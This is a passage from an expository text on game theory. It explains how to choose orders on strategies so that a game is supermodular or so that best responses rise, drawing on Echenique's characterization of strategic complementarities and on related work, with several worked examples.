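Both payoffs now have increasing differences, so the game is supermodular. Its pure equilibria lie on the diagonal, with (B, M) the smallest and (A, L) the largest. To check a table for increasing differences, we only need to compare neighbouring rows and columns, because every larger interaction is a sum of neighbouring ones.

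The sum of the players' payoffs also gives a quick proof that no order makes matching pennies supermodular. The payoffs in each cell add up to 0, so every order works for the sum, but ranking heads above tails for both players does not work for player 2.

Sorting can be less direct when two rows have the same difference in the columns we chose. Research on Monge matrices covers the general case. A table has the Monge property if it satisfies the reverse of the increasing-differences inequality, so we can test a payoff table by multiplying every entry by −1 and looking for row and column orders that give it this property. *Interval matrices with Monge property* (2019) describes an algorithm by Deineko and Filonenko that finds such orders whenever they exist.

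Some problems require the same order for rows and columns, for example when two players have the same strategies and we want to rank them the same way for both. According to *Recognising permuted Demidenko matrices* (2023), algorithms can decide in polynomial time whether a square table has a suitable order. If it has none, *The approximability of MAX CSP with fixed-value constraints* shows that some set of at most four rows and the matching columns already has none. So if no common order makes a symmetric game supermodular, we can prove this using at most four of its strategies.

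The problem is much harder when the table has gaps, either because some profiles are impossible or because we have not observed their payoffs. Rudolf, Deǐneko and Woeginger (1996), in *On the recognition of permuted Supnick and incomplete Monge matrices*, proved that deciding whether a suitable order exists is NP-complete if we require the inequality only where all four entries are present. No algorithm can do this in polynomial time for all such tables unless P = NP.

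With three or more players, we can make one table for each pair by adding both players' payoffs over all strategies of the others. But each player's strategies need a single order that works in every table that includes that player. If each table determines its orders up to reversal, we can compare them and use the test for reversals, which looks for cycles with an odd number of negative links. If ties leave several possible orders, the choice for one pair may restrict the choice for another, and adding the tables does not resolve this.

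These methods put each player's strategies in a single line, so they do not search for orders that leave some pairs of strategies unranked, like the order on stocks in the arms race.

### When only the ranking of payoffs matters

Increasing differences are sufficient but not necessary for rising best responses, so sorting by payoff differences can miss useful orders. In *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019) find the exact condition under which some order on a player's options makes choices monotone. They assume an order on the decision-maker's possible types, which in a game could be the rival's strategies, but no order on the options.

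The condition is that as the type rises, the decision-maker's preference between any two options changes direction at most once. Assuming that no two options give every type the same payoff, Kartik and colleagues prove that this condition holds if and only if the options can be ordered so that choices rise with the type in the strong set order, whichever options are available. If higher types switch from x to x′, x′ must rank above x. If every type strictly prefers the same one of two options, we can often rank the pair either way.

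In the machine game, suppose we rank player 2's strategies in the order K, L, M. Player 1 prefers C to A against K, A to C against L, and C to A against M. The preference between A and C changes twice, so no order on player 1's machines works. With the order M, K, L, player 1 switches from B to C and from C to A as player 2's strategy rises, so the order on player 1's machines is again B, C, A.

The condition is more demanding if the player can choose any lottery over outcomes. Kartik and colleagues show that when there is a lowest and a highest type, every type's utility must be a weighted average of those two types' utilities, apart from a change of scale and an added constant. The weight on the highest type must never fall as the type rises. For example, suppose there are at least three types, the outcome a can be any number, and type θ loses |a − θ|ᶻ. Then the condition holds only if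 z = 2.

The published version, *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments* (2024), extends this analysis to bundles of goods and to consumption over time. In *Convex Choice*, Kartik and Kleiner (2024) let types have several dimensions and ask when the types that make the same choice always form a convex set. This replaces the requirement that they form an interval.

In a game, we also have to find the order on the rival's strategies. If player 1 is never indifferent between two strategies, we can find it by counting. We guess which rival strategy is lowest and note how player 1 ranks its own strategies against it. For each other rival strategy, we count the pairs that player 1 ranks the opposite way. Under a suitable order, a pair that has switched never switches back, so the count never falls as we move up. We therefore sort the rival's strategies by this count and check that no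 pair switches back. If one does, we try another guess for the lowest strategy.

Player 1 ranks the machines B, C, A against M. Compared with that ranking, one pair is reversed against K and all three pairs are reversed against L, so M, K, L is a suitable order for player 2's strategies. Applying the same procedure to player 2's payoffs gives the order B, C, A for player 1's machines.

If player 1 ranks their own strategies differently against each of player 2's strategies, these rankings determine the order of player 2's strategies up to reversal. If the same holds with the players swapped, we only have to check which reversals fit together. But if several of a rival's strategies lead to the same ranking, their order remains open, and we have to choose one that works for both players. Adding the two payoff tables doesn't help, because the sum can lose the single-crossing property.

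*Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) describes this version of the problem with a graph whose nodes are strategy profiles. An arrow joins two profiles that differ in one player's strategy and points to the profile that player prefers. Renaming strategies does not change the graph, so the arrows alone determine whether suitable orders exist. A linear-time algorithm can recover the strategies in each profile from an unlabeled graph, but only up to renaming, so it does not give their order. Biggar and Shames define quasi-supermodular games for strategies that already have an order, and Kartik and colleagues take the order on types as given, so neither paper provides a way to find both players' orders together.

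## Does some order always make best responses rise?

If we can order strategy profiles however we like, most games with a pure equilibrium have an order in which best responses rise. Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, worked out which games do. Let b map each profile to the profile of the players' best responses to it, so that the pure equilibria are the profiles with b(s) = s. The order must make the set of profiles a lattice and make b rise. If players have several best responses, it is enough that whenever x is at or below y, some profile of best responses to x is at or below some profile of best responses to y.

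This condition is weaker than supermodularity. It restricts best responses rather than payoffs, and it uses a single order on whole strategy profiles, whereas a supermodular game has a separate order on each player's strategies.

### Two equilibria are enough

Suppose a game has two pure equilibria, a and z. We can rank a below all other profiles and z above all other profiles, and leave the remaining pairs unranked. Any two unranked profiles then have join z and meet a, so the profiles form a complete lattice.

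Best responses rise in this order. If x is lower than y, then x is a or y is z. If x is a, then a is a best response to x, because a is an equilibrium, and a is at or below any best response to y. If y is z, then z is a best response to y, and z is at or above any best response to x.

The proof uses only the fact that the payoffs give two equilibria. For example, the two producers who each paid a fixed cost of 10 had the equilibria (6, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 6). We can order the strategies so that any two of these are the smallest and largest equilibria. We could make (4, 4) the smallest and (0, 6) the largest, which we could not do by reversing the order of outputs.

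The choice of order also affects whether the join of two equilibria is an equilibrium. In the usual order, the join of equilibria A and B in the six-person network was not an equilibrium. If we keep the same network and members but put "nobody joins" at the bottom and "everybody joins" at the top, and leave the other profiles unranked against each other, the join of A and B is "everybody joins", which is an equilibrium.

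### One equilibrium and no cycles

When a game has only one equilibrium, cycles can limit the orders in which best responses rise. A cycle consists of two or more profiles that simultaneous best responses visit in turn before returning to the start. No order in which b rises can rank two profiles on the same cycle. Suppose x is on a cycle and is at or below the profile that b reaches from x after k rounds. Because b rises, repeatedly applying k more rounds to both sides gives a sequence that never falls. The sequence returns to x, so all its members are equal. *Maximal Compatible Extensions of Partial Orders* (Foldes and Szigeti, 2006) proves this limit on ranking for any function from a set to itself. A total order ranks every pair, so b cannot rise in any total order if it has a cycle.

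Echenique proved that, conversely, if a game has one equilibrium and unique best responses, and b has no cycles, then some total order makes b rise. In a finite game without cycles, repeated best responses reach the equilibrium from every profile, because there are only finitely many profiles. We can build the order by ranking a profile higher the fewer rounds it needs. If two profiles need the same number of rounds, we rank them in the same order as their best-response profiles, and if those coincide, we rank them either way.

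Here is a small game to try this on. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | K | L |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| C | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (A, K).

| Rounds needed to reach (A, K) | Profiles |
|---|---|
| 0 | (A, K) |
| 1 | (B, K) |
| 2 | (A, L), (B, L) |
| 3 | (C, K), (C, L) |

The profiles (A, L) and (B, L) both lead to (B, K), so we may rank them either way. Suppose we put (A, L) lower. Then (C, K), which leads to (A, L), has to be lower than (C, L), which leads to (B, L). From lowest to highest, the order is

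(C, K), (C, L), (A, L), (B, L), (B, K), (A, K),

and the best-response profiles, in the same sequence, are (A, L), (B, L), (B, K), (B, K), (A, K) and (A, K), which never fall.

In this order, switching from A to B moves the profile up when player 2 plays L and down when player 2 plays K. So we can say which profile is higher, but not which of player 1's strategies is higher.

For infinite games, Echenique used nonstandard analysis, which places an infinite set inside a larger one that obeys the rules for finite sets. The existence of the order also follows from an older theorem in Szigeti and Nagy's *Linear extensions of partial orders preserving monotonicity* (1987). If a function without cycles rises in some partial order, we can extend that order to a total one in which the function still rises. Starting from the partial order that ranks no two distinct elements gives Echenique's total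 order.

In infinite games, such an order may exist even though play never approaches the equilibrium. We can turn Echenique's example of a rotating disc into a game. Each of two players picks a point on the disc. Player 1 wants to copy player 2, and player 2 wants player 1's point turned through one radian about the centre. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the centre. From any other profile, best responses circle forever without getting closer to the centre. They never repeat a profile, so some total order makes best responses rise.

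### Games that no order can repair

In matching pennies, player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ. If both show heads, player 2 switches to tails, player 1 follows, player 2 switches back to heads, and player 1 follows again. All four profiles lie on this cycle, so no two of them can be ranked if best responses are to rise. But a lattice with four elements has a lowest element, which ranks below the other three, so no lattice order on the profiles makes best responses rise.

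The quantity game with three producers has a pure equilibrium, in which each sells 3, but no order that makes its strategy profiles a complete lattice also makes best responses rise. If all three sell 0, their best responses are all 6, and if all three sell 6, their best responses are all 0. Suppose best responses rose in such an order, and let p be the join of (0, 0, 0) and (6, 6, 6). Since p is at or above both profiles, b(p) is at or above their best responses, which are the same two profiles. So b(p) is at or above p. Then b takes every profile at or above p to a profile at or above p, and Tarski's theorem gives an equilibrium among them. The same argument from the meet gives an equilibrium at or below both profiles. These two equilibria are different, but the game has only one.

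This argument rules out not only reversals but every way of ordering or measuring each producer's output that leaves a complete lattice.

The same argument works for any cycle, and every finite lattice is complete. So if a finite game has unique best responses, a suitable order on profiles exists exactly when the game has at least two pure equilibria, or has one and no cycles. A finite game with no pure equilibrium always has a cycle. Szigeti (2015), in *Which self-maps appear as lattice endomorphisms?*, found nearly the same condition for a stronger property, that a function takes joins to joins and meets to meets. A function has this property under some lattice order exactly when it has no cycles or has at least two fixed points.

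On infinite sets, a function without cycles may have no fixed point. For example, if two players each want to name a whole number one larger than the other's, their best responses rise in the ordinary order, but the game has no equilibrium. The whole numbers are not a complete lattice, so Tarski's theorem does not apply.

Echenique applied the results to two-player games with two strategies per player. If there are no ties, a player's best response follows one of four patterns: always the first strategy, always the second, the same as the other player's, or the opposite. That makes 16 combinations.

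| Combination | Number | Pure equilibria | Suitable order |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one player always plays the same strategy | 12 | 1, reached within two rounds | Yes |
| Both want to match, or both want to differ | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| One wants to match, the other to differ | 2 | 0 | No |

So a two-by-two game without ties has an order in which best responses rise, unless it has the structure of matching pennies. With ties, the answer can depend on which best response a player chooses. In another of Echenique's examples, player 1 wants to match player 2's strategy. Player 2 is indifferent if player 1 plays the first strategy, and prefers the first if player 1 plays the second. Best responses cycle if player 2 breaks the tie in favour of the second strategy, but they rise if player 2 always plays the first.

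### A separate order for each player

In Echenique's working paper, the order is on whole strategy profiles. For two players with unique best responses, the same constructions work with a separate order on each player's strategies.

Suppose the game has two equilibria. They differ in both players' strategies, because if player 1's strategy were the same in both, player 2's unique best response to it would be too. For each player, we rank the strategy from the first equilibrium lowest and the one from the second highest, and leave the others unranked against each other. Any move up by player 2 then starts from player 2's lowest strategy or ends at player 2's highest. Because these strategies form the two equilibria, player 1's best response to player 2's lowest strategy is player 1's own lowest, and player 1's best response to player 2's highest is player 1's own highest. So player 1's best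 response never falls, and neither does player 2's.

If a finite game has one equilibrium and no cycles, we count alternating best responses instead of rounds. In the game above, player 2's best response to C is L, player 1's to L is B, player 2's to B is K, and player 1's to K is A. We rank a strategy higher the later it comes in this sequence, so from lowest to highest, player 1's order is C, B, A and player 2's is L, K. Both best responses then rise. In finite two-player games with unique best responses, separate orders therefore exist whenever an order on profiles does.

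These orders can succeed where reversals and smooth coordinates fail. Suppose two players each choose a number from −1 to 1. Player 1 wants to choose minus half of player 2's number, and player 2 wants to copy player 1. In the usual order, player 1's best response falls and player 2's rises, and no reversal makes both rise. Both do rise if we rank numbers closer to 0 as higher and choose the right order for pairs of equal size, such as 0.8 and −0.8. We rank the positive number higher if the size is above 1/2, the negative number if it is above 1/4 and up to 1/2, the positive number again in the next band down, and so on. Player 1's best response halves a number and changes its sign, which moves it down one band, where the ranking of signs is reversed, so the order is preserved. Player 2's best response rises because copying preserves any order.

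In the earlier game with two-component strategies, no smooth coordinates made both best responses rise, but we can order each player's strategies so that both do. A round of responses multiplies a strategy by about −0.59 in one direction and −3.41 in another, so 0 is the only strategy that returns to itself after any number of rounds. Szigeti and Nagy's theorem then gives a total order on player 1's strategies in which the round trip rises. Player 2's best response is always the opposite of player 1's strategy, so we can rank player 2's strategies in the same order as the player 1 strategies they respond to.

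With three players, there may be no separate orders on the players' strategies that make every best response rise. Suppose two tennis partners each go to the court exactly when the other does, and a reserve player goes exactly when one of the partners would otherwise be alone. There are two pure equilibria, one where nobody goes and one where only the two partners go, so a suitable order on profiles exists. But with two strategies per player, each separate order must rank either going or staying home higher. If the partners' orders agree, raising one partner's strategy from the lowest profile and then the other's changes the reserve's best response from home to court and back to home. If their orders are opposite, the same moves change it from court to home and back to court. In both cases, the reserve's best response rises at one step and falls at the other, however we order the reserve's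 strategies.

The order on profiles avoids the problem because the reserve stays home in both the lowest profile, where nobody goes to the court, and the highest, where only the partners go. If each player's strategies were ordered separately, the lowest and highest profiles would differ in every player's strategy, so the reserve would have to go to the court in one of them.

The published version, Echenique (2004), *A characterization of strategic complementarities*, includes a further application to two-player finite games with an ordinal potential, a function on profiles that rises exactly when a player gains by switching strategy. Without ties, every such game has an order that makes best responses rise. The game has a pure equilibrium where the potential is highest. If players take turns to best respond, each change raises the potential, so they can never return to a profile they have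 left. In a two-player game with one equilibrium, a cycle of simultaneous best responses would imply a cycle of alternating ones, so simultaneous best responses cannot cycle either.

The argument fails for three players. The quantity game with three producers has a potential, but when all three best-respond simultaneously, their quantities alternate between 0 and 6.

### What the extreme equilibria then exclude

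In a supermodular game, every strategy that survives repeated deletion of dominated strategies lies between the smallest and largest equilibria. When Echenique's order makes two equilibria the smallest and largest of all profiles, these bounds still hold, but they rule out no strategies because every profile lies between them.

Milgrom and Roberts's result about learning weakens in the same way, because it depends on the range of recent play. If a rival has recently played two unranked strategies, their join is the highest strategy and their meet is the lowest, so the range includes all of the rival's strategies.

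When a game has several equilibria, one order may give informative bounds even if another gives vacuous ones, although Echenique infers that the bounds are essentially vacuous in all such games. For the two producers with a fixed cost, reversing the order of one producer's outputs makes (6, 0) the largest equilibrium and (0, 6) the smallest, so no output above 6 survives. If we keep these two equilibria at the ends but leave all other outputs unranked against each other, an output of 12 also lies between 0 and 6, and the bounds no longer exclude it.

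In some games, no order does better. Suppose two friends each choose one of two cafés. They get 2 each if they both choose the first, 1 each if they both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. If they start at different cafés and both best respond, they keep swapping. An order that makes best responses rise cannot rank these two profiles against each other, because each leads to the other. Neither can then be the lowest or highest of the four profiles, so the lowest and highest must be the two equilibria. No valid bound could be narrower anyway, because each café is part of an equilibrium.

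Echenique found the same in a game with four strategies each, where the middle two strategies form a kind of matching pennies. Every profile except the two equilibria at the ends lies on a cycle, so any suitable order puts those equilibria at the top and bottom. Szigeti shows that if a function has two fixed points and all the other elements form one cycle of at least three, the only suitable lattice has the fixed points at the top and bottom and leaves the other elements unranked against each other.

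When there is only one pure equilibrium, the bounds coincide, but rising best responses alone do not make them valid. In the game with strategies A, B and C, every strategy survives repeated deletion. A is best against K, B is best against L, and C is best if K and L are equally likely, since it earns 2 while A and B each earn 1.5 on average. K is best against A and B, and L is best against C. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which player 1 plays A and C with equal probability and player 2 plays K two thirds of the time.

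This game has only one pure equilibrium, but it also has a mixed one. If the game were quasi-supermodular in some order, the pure equilibrium would be its only equilibrium, so no order gives it the required payoff conditions. Best responses do rise when we order player 1's strategies as C, B, A and player 2's as L, K. But single crossing fails in that order because B is better than C against L and worse against K.

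We also need a lot of information to draw these orders. For the order with two extreme equilibria, we must already know both equilibria. For the order that counts rounds, we must follow best responses from every profile to the end. In the arms race, by contrast, we could see from the payoffs that stocks were the right coordinates, and then use the order to find the equilibrium.

### When a change in conditions rules out every order

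A finding about how equilibria move can rule out every order, even when each situation has a suitable one by itself. Echenique gives two abstract examples, which we can turn into games. In each game, two players choose A, B or C and have the same best responses as each other. The last column applies to both games.

| Other player's strategy | Before the change, game 1 | Before the change, game 2 | After the change |
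|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | B |
| B | A | C | B |
| C | B | A | A |

In both games, the change moves the only equilibrium from (A, A) to (B, B). Neither game has cycles before or after the change, so in each situation some order makes best responses rise. To explain the move as a rise in equilibrium, we need an order that puts (A, A) below (B, B).

The usual explanation for a rise is that the change increases every player's incentive to move up, so best responses to each profile rise. In game 1, the best responses to (C, C) fall from (B, B) to (A, A), and no order can make this explanation work.

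In game 2, we ask only that best responses rise with the others' strategies both before and after the change. Before the change, the best-response profiles to (A, A) and (B, B) are (A, A) and (C, C). Since (A, A) is lower than (B, B), (A, A) must be at or below (C, C). After the change, the best-response profiles to (A, A) and (C, C) are (B, B) and (A, A), so (B, B) must be at or below (A, A). This contradicts (A, A) being lower than (B, B).

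Echenique therefore uses evidence on how equilibria move to restrict the choice of order. If we know only which equilibria a game has, we can usually find an order that makes best responses rise. If we also know how the equilibria respond to a tax or a cost, there may be no such order that fits the evidence.

### Natural and chosen orders

How widely the theory applies therefore depends on whether the order of strategies is fixed by the question or chosen by the modeller. Many economic questions fix it. If we ask whether a tax reduces output, "higher" has to mean more output. On this view, complementarity is a fairly narrow property, because in many games best responses are not monotone in the natural order. Vives and Vravosinos contrast this with the view that the order is a modelling choice. They note that most games have complementarities if we can choose the order after finding the equilibria,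 but consider this insight "not very useful in practice".

Echenique defends the analyst's freedom to choose the order, arguing that "how strategies are ordered is never part of the description of a game". Heads is not naturally higher than tails, and neither café is higher than the other. We can still use a chosen order to answer questions about the natural one. When we reverse the order of one producer's outputs, a move up means that one producer sells more and the other less. In the order with two extreme equilibria, a move up must start from the bottom profile or end at the top one, so we learn much less from being told that the equilibrium has risen.

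Echenique calls the theorem about several equilibria a negative result because it implies that complementarity alone predicts very little. Vives and Vravosinos agree that complementarity needs additional structure. Echenique compares it to compactness in topology, which guarantees, for example, that a continuous function has a maximum. Compactness is a powerful tool even though mathematicians can make most spaces they work with compact by adding points.

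Echenique gives several examples of what additional structure can do. In a particular game, we can iterate best responses from the highest and lowest profiles and see how far apart the limits are. Amir studies quantity competition using complementarity together with the way price depends on total output, and obtains results about actual markets that the order that puts two equilibria at its extremes cannot give. In global games, where each player receives a slightly different private signal about the payoffs, complementarity helps show that there is only one equilibrium.
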